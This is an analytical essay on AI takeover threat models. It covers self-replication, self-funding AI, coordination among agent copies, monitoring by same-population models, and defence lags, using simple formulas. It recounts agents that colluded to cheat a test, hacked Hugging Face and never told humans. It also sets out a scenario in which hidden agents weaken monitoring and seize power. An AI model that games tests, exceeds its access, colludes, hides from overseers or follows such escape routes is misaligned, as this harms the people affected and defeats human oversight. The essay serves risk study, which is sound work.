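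Large models are more capable but harder to spread, because they need scarce hardware and are easier to detect. Small models can hide on ordinary devices but would be worse at planning, persuading people and beating human opponents. The first AI to survive in the wild is therefore unlikely to be the one with the best chance of taking over. It also may not have escaped on its own. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using self-replicating agents.

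That tension may ease over time. In some of Palisade's runs, agents downloaded the model's weights from a public website, without being told to, instead of copying them from the original machine. Surviving copies could presumably download a better model in the same way once someone released one that fit their hardware. Copies that were harmless when they first spread might then become more dangerous as AI in general improved. In that case, the threshold would come first, and the odds of takeover would rise later and more gradually.

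An AI may not need to copy itself onto stolen machines to take over. Companies already run many copies of their models on the best hardware available, so an AI that took control of its developer's data centres would start with far more computing power than one hiding on stolen machines.

For these reasons it makes sense to treat replication mainly as a warning sign. AISI tests for it as a precursor to AI evading human control. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved further away from treating it as a danger threshold. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously. In 2024 the company demoted the ability to a "checkpoint", and in 2026 removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases.

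Dropping self-replication from the thresholds seems harder to justify now than when the models mostly failed the tests. An AI that can replicate against real defences has shown that it can break into computers, carry out a long plan and recover when something goes wrong, which would all help in almost any route to takeover. Unlike most warning signs, self-replication may be impossible to undo once it happens outside a laboratory.

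## Does the ability to support itself create a threshold?

An AI reaches *break-even* when its income covers the cost of running it. It could then rent computers without anyone's help, but it would still depend on people to run the rental company, make the chips and maintain the electricity grid. An AI that didn't need people for any of this would be independent of humans. People discussing self-supporting AI often treat these two conditions as one, although an AI could meet the first many years before the second.

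### The break-even condition

Suppose a copy of an AI earns r dollars a month, spends c on computing, and loses an average of l to fraud, frozen accounts and seized funds. It supports itself if

r > c + l.

A copy with money left over can save up to start another one. If starting a copy costs k dollars, the number of copies grows by a fraction (r − c − l)/k each month.

Suppose computing and losses come to $1,000 a month for each copy, and starting a new copy costs another $1,000. If each copy earns $1,050 a month, the population grows by 5% a month and needs about 12 years to grow a thousandfold. If each earns $1,500, it needs about 17 months. If each earns $950, the copies gradually run out of money. As with copying and removal, the growth rate passes smoothly through zero, so a population just above break-even hardly grows. Growth is also slow if copies have to buy their own hardware.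 With a start-up cost of $20,000, a population would need about 23 years to grow a thousandfold even if each copy had a surplus of $500 a month.

The condition applies only to an AI that pays for its own computing. Copies on stolen computers have almost no computing costs, so they can multiply without earning money.

Even a profitable AI would eventually run short of customers. If customers spend M dollars a month on the kinds of work it can do, N copies earn an average of M/N each, and growth stops when N reaches M/(c + l). With $10 million of work a month and monthly costs of $1,000 per copy, the limit is 10,000 copies. More capable AI can do more kinds of work, so this limit should rise with capability, but probably one kind of work at a time.

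Prices would fall too, because customers won't pay an escaped AI much more than the cost of computing if anyone can rent an equally good model. Freelancers on Upwork already face some of this pressure. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the platform's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while the average income per contract fell by 13%. Upwork's managers also said that AI was hurting demand for contracts worth $500 or less, many of which cover work clients can now do themselves with a chatbot. Larger jobs seem to be holding up better. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found bigger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. An escaped AI would therefore find fewer simple jobs to do.

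An AI running a business can't legally open a bank account, so it would need a false identity or a person to act for it. Banks and tax authorities have more reason to investigate a large business than a small one. If losses per copy rise as the business grows, it will stop growing before it runs out of customers.

### What AI agents have earned

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the instructions quoted in software developer Simon Willison's *Project Vend*. It could search the web, message customers and set prices. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Claude lost money, partly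 because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a huge discount.

The business did better in a second phase, with newer models, better tools and extra machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, although The Decoder notes that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained serious obstacles. The agents also relied on people for physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven AI-run vending machines whose agents choose the stock and set prices, but can pay Andon Labs to restock them. The profit on snacks must also cover the model's computing costs before such a shop breaks even.

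Simulations make it easier to compare models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and deals with hostile suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The agent's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, the best of three models running competing machines. That is about 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is unfair to the AI because competition can push prices down. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

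Computing is a large cost even for a simulated snack business. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, an agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run. Its instructions set the price at $100 per million, so its output costs $6,000 to $10,000 per run.

The Remote Labor Index tests work closer to what an AI might sell online. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it from real freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

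These rates allow a rough estimate of income. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an average price of $632.60 for the 240 projects. If an AI is equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects, Fable 5 would earn about $100 per attempt, Opus 4.8 about $53, and GPT-5.5 about $40. The researchers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project and the other two up to $50, so Fable 5 would make a profit only if it spent less than $100 on average. All three could be fairly close to breaking even, but only if clients paid an AI as much as they paid a professional and kept hiring it when it failed at least five times out of six.

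Half of the projects pay $200 or less. An AI that spends $150 per attempt would need to succeed 24% of the time to break even on an average-priced project, and 75% of the time on a $200 project. It would therefore break even on different kinds of work at different times, which makes a sudden jump in its total income less likely.

An agent could earn more by bidding only on projects it could complete, but it would have to know which ones those were. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work. Its automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%.

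A self-supporting AI would also have to find clients and negotiate with them, which the index doesn't test. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

Success on the index also doesn't fall as projects get longer, so METR's time horizon can't predict when AI will break even in this market. This casts some doubt on using time horizons to estimate how quickly the odds of a successful takeover would rise, because a takeover would involve many kinds of work besides programming.

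One experiment produced a small surplus through simulated theft. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find exploitable flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. GPT-5 found flaws worth $3,694 and cost $3,476 to run, a surplus of about 6%. A real thief would face higher losses than a freelancer, since victims and the police would try to recover the money.

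### Who already pays the bills

An AI inside a company doesn't need to break even, because the company pays for its computing. When the first Project Vend shop lost money, Anthropic gave it better models and tools. An AI attempting a takeover from its developer's data centres could keep using their computers until someone cut off its access.

Breaking even matters more for an AI that nobody is paying for, such as a group of escaped copies that can't steal enough computing power. Income would let them last longer and hire people for tasks they couldn't do themselves. But income helps even before they break even. With $12,000 in savings, they would last one year if they lost $1,000 a month, and ten years if they lost $100 a month. If they had a 1% chance of taking over in each year they survived, their overall chance would be 1% in the first case and almost 10% in the second.

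### What AI still needs from people

Money is useful to an AI only while people are willing to sell it what it needs. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models how long this dependence could protect humans from an AI that doesn't care about them. The model tests whether trade can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other. For humans, the comparison is with the world before AI.

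In the model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's output is its capability, κ, multiplied by its share of the resources, but only if humans receive enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise the AI produces only a fraction, θ, of that amount. This fraction measures the AI's independence, and ranges from 0 if it can produce nothing without humans to 1 if it can produce just as much without them.

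If the AI keeps all the resources, it produces κθ. If it gives humans a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x), so it gains from the exchange only if x is less than 1 − θ. Humans gain only if x is more than h, the share that would leave them as well off as before AI. As long as h is also enough to keep them working, both sides can gain only if

θ < 1 − h.

Capability cancels out of this condition because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without human help.

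In one of Mohseni's examples, AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so humans need only a third of them to be as well off as before. Exchange can benefit both sides only while the AI's independence, θ, is below 2/3. An AI with a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.5 produces 50 alone. If it gives humans 40% of the resources, it produces 60, and humans are also better off than before. If its independence rises to 0.7, it produces 70 alone, but no more than 67 if it gives humans the third they need. With a capability of 1,000, it would produce 700 alone and no more than 667 through exchange, so it would still do better alone.

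Below the limit, a good bargain is possible but not guaranteed. An AI with enough bargaining power could give humans just enough to keep them working, which might be less than they had before AI. In one illustrative path that Mohseni traces, the AI's bargaining power and independence both rise, and exchange stops leaving humans better off when independence is only about 0.34. Competition among AIs for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ. Competition among humans would lower it, because groups that can supply the same thing undercut each other. The leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as chips or data centres.

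Humans also have leverage if they can damage the AI. Suppose they could destroy 10 units of output if the AI refused to deal. An AI with a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.7 would be left with 60 if it refused, but would keep 67 if it gave humans their third. Capability matters in this case because the same damage is a smaller share of a more capable AI's output. An AI with a capability of 1,000 would still refuse, since it would be left with 690 rather than the 667 it would keep by dealing.

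The exchange condition does not depend on capability, so an AI could be far more capable than humans and still have a reason to trade with them. Mohseni expects exchange to fail as AI advances because the paper assumes that independence rises with capability. That is plausible, since AI that could do all human work, together with robots that could run the whole supply chain for computing, would no longer need people. But Mohseni allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case AI might continue to depend on people. The level of independence at which exchange fails can also change. If AI made resources ten times as productive for humans, humans would need only a tenth as much, and exchange could work until independence reached 0.9.

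### Independence and the odds of takeover

An AI that passes Mohseni's limit would not necessarily be able to take over, because the model compares peaceful bargains and doesn't estimate who would win a conflict. Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from humans, but points out that the AI could leave them worse off without a war, by outbidding them for land and energy.

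The benefits of exchange also shrink gradually, and they are worth almost nothing to the AI by the time it reaches the limit where a good bargain becomes impossible. In the example with a capability of 100, the most the AI can gain while leaving humans no worse off than before is about 17 when its independence is 0.5, 7 when it is 0.6 and 2 when it is 0.65.

Dependence on human workers does make some kinds of takeover harder. An AI that killed or disabled everyone would lose the people who run the power stations and chip factories it relied on. If it could gain lasting control only by replacing those workers, its odds of success could rise late and abruptly. A factory that lacks one essential part may produce nothing, so an AI that could do 95% of the jobs in the supply chain might be no more independent than one that could do half. The last few jobs would then be a missing piece like the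 one Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

An AI wouldn't need to replace every human worker as soon as it took over. It would need electricity and repairs almost immediately, but its existing chips would keep working after the chip factories stopped. If a tenth of its working chips failed each year, it would still have 59% of them after five years, and it could use that time to automate the remaining jobs. An AI that could keep running for longer without human workers would have better odds, so its chance of success could rise well before it was fully independent. It could also keep people working by paying them, threatening them or hiding who their employer was. A takeover could therefore succeed while humans still ran the factories, as long as they couldn't regain control.

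Companies would probably automate mines, power stations, factories and repair work at different times, for ordinary commercial reasons. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared over decades as tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Mohseni recommends monitoring both how capable AI is and how much of the labour, chips and power it needs still depends on people. If robots took over the factories that supply a model, its chance of surviving without humans would go up even if its test scores stayed the same.

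## Does coordination among many instances create a threshold?

A company that runs a capable AI usually runs thousands of copies of it at once. If a takeover needed many of those copies to act together, its odds of success would depend on both how many joined in and how capable each one was. When the number of copies is large, a small change in either can change the odds greatly.

Suppose that 1,000 agents decide independently whether to join an attempt, each with probability q, and that the attempt succeeds if at least half of them join. Raising q from 0.48 to 0.52 raises the chance of success from about 11% to about 90%. Larger groups need a smaller increase in q for the same rise, about 13 percentage points with 100 agents but 0.4 with 100,000.

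But copies of one model aren't independent. They share weights, so whatever inclines one copy to join will incline the others too. If all 1,000 always make the same choice, the chance of success is q, and raising q by four percentage points raises that chance by only four points.

Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they share a disposition but see different things. Suppose a shared factor, such as the wording of their instructions, can move every copy's q up or down together by as much as 20 points, with every shift equally likely. The average q then has to rise from about 34% to 66% to raise the odds from 10% to 90%, which is eight times as far as with independent agents. The curve is flatter mostly because an outsider doesn't know which wording the agents will get. For any particular wording, the outcome is still close to certain one way or the other.

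A takeover attempt is also harder to keep secret when more copies are involved, since a single report to humans might be enough to stop it. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting the attempt, there is a 37% chance that none of them does. If each has a 1% chance, at least one report is almost certain. Humans lose this protection if the copies share a disposition not to report.

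### What each expects the others to do

So far each agent's willingness to join has been fixed, but people deciding whether to join a risky venture usually look at what others are doing. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup is mostly a coordination game. Officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid a war within the army, so each one's choice depends on what they expect the rest to do. This explains why plotters so often try to seize the radio station. A confident broadcast that the coup has succeeded can convince officers that the rest will go along with it, so the coup can succeed even if most of them would have preferred to keep the government.

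Participation in such a game can jump after a small change in one person's willingness to join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the example of a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot regardless, a second will riot if one other person does, a third if two others do, and so on. Everyone ends up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first person riots. The crowds differ only in the second person's threshold, and no one is stronger in one crowd than in the other.

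This kind of threshold depends on what each participant expects the others to do, so an AI population could cross it without becoming more capable. Copies of a model may also cross it more easily than officers do, because a copy's own inclination is good evidence of what the other copies will choose, while an officer has to guess what colleagues will do.

### How many language models can agree

Coordination among many instances could create a capability threshold if weaker models can't coordinate in large groups at all. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* by giving each agent one of two opinions at random, with no reason to prefer either. They then picked agents one at a time, showed each the current opinions of all the others, and asked it to choose again. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement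 in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

For nearly all of the models, one formula described the choices well. Let m be the balance of opinion, running from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. The chance that an agent picks the first is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0 each choice is a coin toss. Up to β = 1, the group stays roughly evenly split, and above 1 a lasting majority forms. By this formula, the majority settles at about 59% when β is 1.01, 75% when it is 1.1 and 98% when it is 2. So there is a real threshold here, but the majority grows from nothing without a gap. The curve is extremely steep just past the threshold, and still continuous.

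Full agreement requires a higher β than a lasting majority does. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a critical size beyond which agreement becomes practically unattainable. They estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. They give a comparable figure of about 200 for informal human groups.

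The critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. If that trend is real and a takeover needed a few thousand agents to agree on one plan without a leader, a modest gain in capability could take agreement from almost impossible to achievable. Both conditions are doubtful, because the trend rests on a handful of models from 2023 and 2024, and agents attempting a takeover could appoint a leader.

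It's also unclear what the critical size measures. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-tested the result and attributed it to perception. Agents recognized a strong majority in groups of any size, but got worse at noticing a narrow one as the list of opinions grew. If that is right, a simple running tally might remove the limit. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference when they gave models plain counting tasks of varying length, and they think the limit has to do with the social setting. The two papers also give different critical sizes for Llama 3 70B, about 50 and about 30, perhaps because the larger figure requires only that β exceed 1.

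Agents can reach agreement without seeing the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random and rewarded both if they chose the same name from a list of ten. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a population. Groups of 24 still settled on a single name, and with three of the four models they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups as large as 200 also settled on a single name.

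In one experiment, researchers let a group of AI agents settle on a shared name, then added agents that always used a different one. Below a certain number, the added agents had only a limited effect, and above it the whole population switched to their name. The share needed for this switch depended on the model and on which name the group had settled on. Earlier theories of human groups put that share between 10% and 40%, and one set of experiments with people put it at about 25%. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports simulations with up to 10,000 agents, in which the share needed approached a fixed value as the population grew. Switching a large population this way therefore takes a proportionally large minority, which an AI that can copy itself might be able to supply.

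Critics suggested that the models in Ashery and colleagues' experiment might be reproducing something from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that groups developed preferences for particular names even when individual agents had none at the start. This makes simple recall a less plausible explanation. However, agreeing on an arbitrary name is very different from agreeing to do something dangerous.

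Later studies found weaker coordination. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number when no agent had a preference about which. The groups often failed even without saboteurs, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were stalls and timeouts rather than agreement on a corrupted value. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports that openly available models mostly couldn't reach consensus unless they could communicate with the whole group. Models that could talk only to their neighbours generally did no better than random moves, and sometimes did worse. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), some models confidently agreed, but on false claims, which would be a poor basis for a takeover plan.

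These results don't show that newer models have lost the ability De Marzo and colleagues measured, because the tasks differ and much of the later work used open or small models. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* used models with at most nine billion parameters, and most of the evidence about the strongest models comes from an accident.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all access the same store of software packages. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages there and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

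OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to several of its private databases.

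The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within an hour of the first message, one agent proposed a way to work out the hidden data for any task. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead they spent days on ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

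Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers. None of the categories concerned taking control from people, although 66 agents showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

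The agents organised themselves quite well. One with a large remaining budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients delegated parts of theirs to other agents. Agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky actions, and later a way to sign messages to prevent impersonation. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the rest, although many of those who did so already believed they would fail. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability couldn't have, even with much more time. The group also had false alarms, broken agreements and open conflicts, and one agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes plan before going ahead.

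Participation in the attack rose much as it does in Singh's account of coups. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part until one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose to over 90% within hours. The models were the same, so their capability hadn't changed, but the attack now had a working method and the agents could see many others taking part. The comparison with coups is imperfect, because an officer who joins a failed coup may go to prison, while these agents had little to lose.

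Shared dispositions probably mattered too. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, and one researcher thought this might explain why they so readily took orders from each other. Ajeya Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that training had also made the agents very persistent at tasks that look impossible.

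But the copies didn't all make the same decision. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway.

None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues found three to six that considered it, some of which reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. If agents decide independently, the absence of reports across 1,300 transcripts is strong evidence against a 1% chance of reporting per agent, but it would happen more than a quarter of the time if the chance were 0.1%. The transcripts also can't show what the agents would have done if reporting had been easy, or if the plan had been to overthrow people rather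 than to fool a scorer.

The attack faded early on July 12, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Hundreds of agents had coordinated for days without permission, but they depended on computers they didn't control, and losing those computers ended most of the attack. The message board remained, and according to Cotra's reading of OpenAI's report, agents based on a different model found the old messages on July 19, built on them, and completed one of the projects the first group had failed to finish.

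### More than halfway to takeover?

Soon after the investigation, Cotra wrote that compared with the cheating on tests known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was describing how far AI behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation between agents, ambition and deceptiveness, not estimating the probability of a takeover. She thought another jump of that size could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company.

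On August 30 she expanded the passage. She expected AI agents to be capable of such a rogue deployment within about six months, and described how it might lead to a takeover. The hidden agents would weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would gain control of its operations and the development of later AI. By then, governments and militaries might also depend on those systems, which would let the agents seize power by force.

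One reader listed possible mechanisms for a takeover, from robots to nuclear weapons, and objected that most of them wouldn't be available within six months. That is a good argument against a takeover so soon, but Cotra's forecast was about the first stage. Another reader asked why OpenAI hadn't simply run the test on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other, which suggests that the incident was as much evidence of weak precautions as of strong AI. A third doubted that "rogue" was the right word for agents trying so hard to complete their assigned task. The word may well misdescribe their motives, but agents that break into another company's servers to pass a test could also be dangerous when pursuing a larger goal.

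Even if Cotra is right about the distance, the odds of success still depend heavily on how likely each remaining stage is to work. If five stages remain, the whole plan has a 3% chance of working when each stage has a 50% chance, and a 59% chance when each has a 90% chance. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Opus 4.6 got halfway on average and never finished. The qualities Cotra compared also partly concern whether AI systems would attempt a takeover, which the success curve leaves out. An AI could become much more ambitious and deceptive while its chance of winning stayed near zero, or it could become able to win without any visible change in its behaviour.

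### Monitors from the same population

Companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI, which can create its own tipping point. Mohseni, whose bargaining model appeared in the previous section, also considers a population of aligned and misaligned AI variants, each of which grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned variants leave a share x to humans. Misaligned variants leave humans nothing, but they lose a fraction σ of their resources if a monitor catches them, which happens with probability q₀ when every monitor is aligned.

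If the monitors come from the same population, some of them will be misaligned, and the model assumes that those catch nobody. When a share z of the population is misaligned, the expected penalty therefore falls to σq₀(1 − z). Misaligned variants shrink if this is more than x and spread if it is less, so the tipping point is

z = 1 − x/(σq₀).

For example, if aligned variants leave humans 0.2 of their resources and the expected penalty for misaligned variants is 0.4 when all monitors are aligned, the tipping point is 1 − 0.2/0.4, or 50% misaligned. With 40% of the population misaligned, the penalty is 0.24, so misaligned variants keep 0.76 of their resources while aligned ones keep 0.8, and the misaligned variants die out. With 60% misaligned, the penalty falls to 0.16, so misaligned variants keep 0.84 and take over. If the monitors came from outside the population, the penalty would stay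 at 0.4 and misaligned variants would die out from any starting share below 100%.

In the long run, this is a true discontinuity. A population that starts at 49% misaligned ends at zero, while one that starts at 51% ends at 100%. But the change can be slow. If an AI that kept everything would double its resources every month, the rise from 51% to 90% would take about five years, which might give people time to notice.

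More capable AI could also lower the tipping point by getting better at avoiding detection. In the example, the tipping point falls from 50% to 20% if the expected penalty drops from 0.4 to 0.25, and it disappears at 0.2, below which even a single misaligned variant can spread. A drop in the penalty to below about 0.29 would therefore be enough to make a population that is 30% misaligned deteriorate instead of recover.

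The model's assumption of gradual growth fits a market with many competing variants better than a company that runs one AI system. A company that switches to a new system may replace most of its agents within days. If the new system were misaligned, the misaligned share could pass the tipping point at once, regardless of the growth rates. In the model, a misaligned monitor is also useless to humans, which might be too pessimistic if misaligned variants wanted different things and had reasons to report each other.

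Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, but this is already difficult. Wijk and colleagues had far more text than they could read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. They found that it often took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have caught a lie.

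## Do human defences keep pace?

A success curve holds human defences fixed, but people keep changing their defences while AI improves. Better defences push the curve to the right, so an AI needs more capability to get the same odds. Suppose an AI scoring 100 on some capability scale has a 50% chance of taking over today, and a year of work on defences raises the score needed for those odds to 120. If the best AI also reaches 120 in that year, its odds are still 50%. Even if the curve for any one year's defences was almost vertical, the odds would stay flat over time while defences kept pace, and would rise sharply only if defences fell behind.

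### What a lag costs

The ratio form of the contest formula, Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Hᵐ), gives a rough idea of how much falling behind matters. If the strength of the AI side (A) and of the human side (H) both double every four months, and humans are four months behind, the AI side is always twice as strong. Its chance of success then stays at 67% if the exponent m is 1 and 94% if m is 4.

Keeping pace therefore stops the odds from rising but doesn't lower them. Whether the constant level is safe depends on humans' other advantages. If humans also have ten times the resources, the AI side is a fifth as strong, and its chance of success is 17% if m is 1 and 0.2% if m is 4.

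The table gives the odds when neither side has any advantage apart from the lag.

| Human lag | Strength doubles every | AI strength relative to humans | AI's odds if m = 1 | AI's odds if m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 months | 4 months | 1.4 | 59% | 80% |
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 | 67% | 94% |
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 | 80% | 99.6% |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 | 89% | 99.98% |

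If human defences double each year while the AI side grows eightfold, the ratio between them grows fourfold a year. The AI's odds take about 38 months to rise from 10% to 90% if m is 1, and nine or ten months if m is 4. If defences didn't improve at all, the rise would take about 25 months and six months respectively. Doubling the defences every year therefore delays the rise by about a year in a contest that often comes down to luck (m = 1), and by about three months in a decisive one (m = 4).

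A fixed lag also leaves defenders further behind when AI progress speeds up, as the fourth row of the table shows. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (the uncertainty range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times). That estimate is based on scores on a capability index, which may not translate directly into strength in a conflict. But defenders who take four months to respond to each new model now face a bigger change each time.

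### When growth on both sides helps the defender

The ratio formula assumes that multiplying both sides' strength by the same number doesn't change the odds. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives reasons to doubt this. In its models of invasions and cyberattacks, increasing both sides' investment equally helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

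Take a computer system with 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them independently, and attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. If attackers find A flaws and defenders find D, the attackers can expect to have

A × (100 − D)/100

flaws they can use. When each side finds 10, the attackers have about 9, because the two sides have mostly found different ones. When each side finds 50, the attackers have 25. After that, the defenders' growing coverage matters more. The attackers are back to 9 when each side finds 90, and have none when both find all 100.

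Even a permanent lead over defenders eventually stops helping attackers. If a system has 100 flaws and attackers always put in twice as much effort as defenders, they have 18 usable flaws when defenders have found 10, 50 when defenders have found 50, and only 10 when defenders have found 90. By then the attackers have found every flaw, so extra effort gets them nothing.

This is encouraging, but the benefit may come very late. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, there is still a 99% chance that the attackers found the one the defenders missed, so an attacker who needs only one way in is almost as well off as before. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but companies keep releasing new software.

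Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that AI tools might lead attackers and defenders to find more of the same flaws, which would favour defenders. If both sides used the same model with equal effort, and it always found the same flaws, attackers would have none left to exploit.

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect people until they install the fix. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI found in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it created a security problem. But they didn't release a new version at the time, so people using the released version remained unprotected for months.

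How soon defenders benefit from growth probably depends on how much they have to protect. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall, which is much more than twice as useful along the whole border as along half of it, because attackers can go around half a wall. An AI company might be able to guard every exit from its data centres, since there are a limited number of them, but protecting every computer, bank and power station in the world is a much larger job. Growth on both sides could therefore make it harder for an AI to escape from its developer but easier for an escaped AI to do damage.

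Death rates in war show no clear long-run trend despite huge changes in weapons, which some people find reassuring. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offence and defence. That seems right. Attacks could become much easier without causing more deaths if governments launched fewer of them for fear of retaliation, and an AI might not have the same fear.

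### What AI agents could get away with in early 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) compares the defences inside AI companies with the agents they were meant to contain. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the agents were able and inclined to start a rogue deployment, the kind of hidden group that Cotra described, and whether they could have made it hard to stop.

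METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The agents' odds therefore depended heavily on which defence they faced. They might have got past routine monitoring, but not a company determined to find them. The stronger defence helps only if something prompts the company to look, so a small group of agents that attracted no attention might never face it.

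When progress was easy to check, the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what opponents would do, all of which a takeover would probably require. On hard tasks, they often deceived people or exceeded their permissions. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

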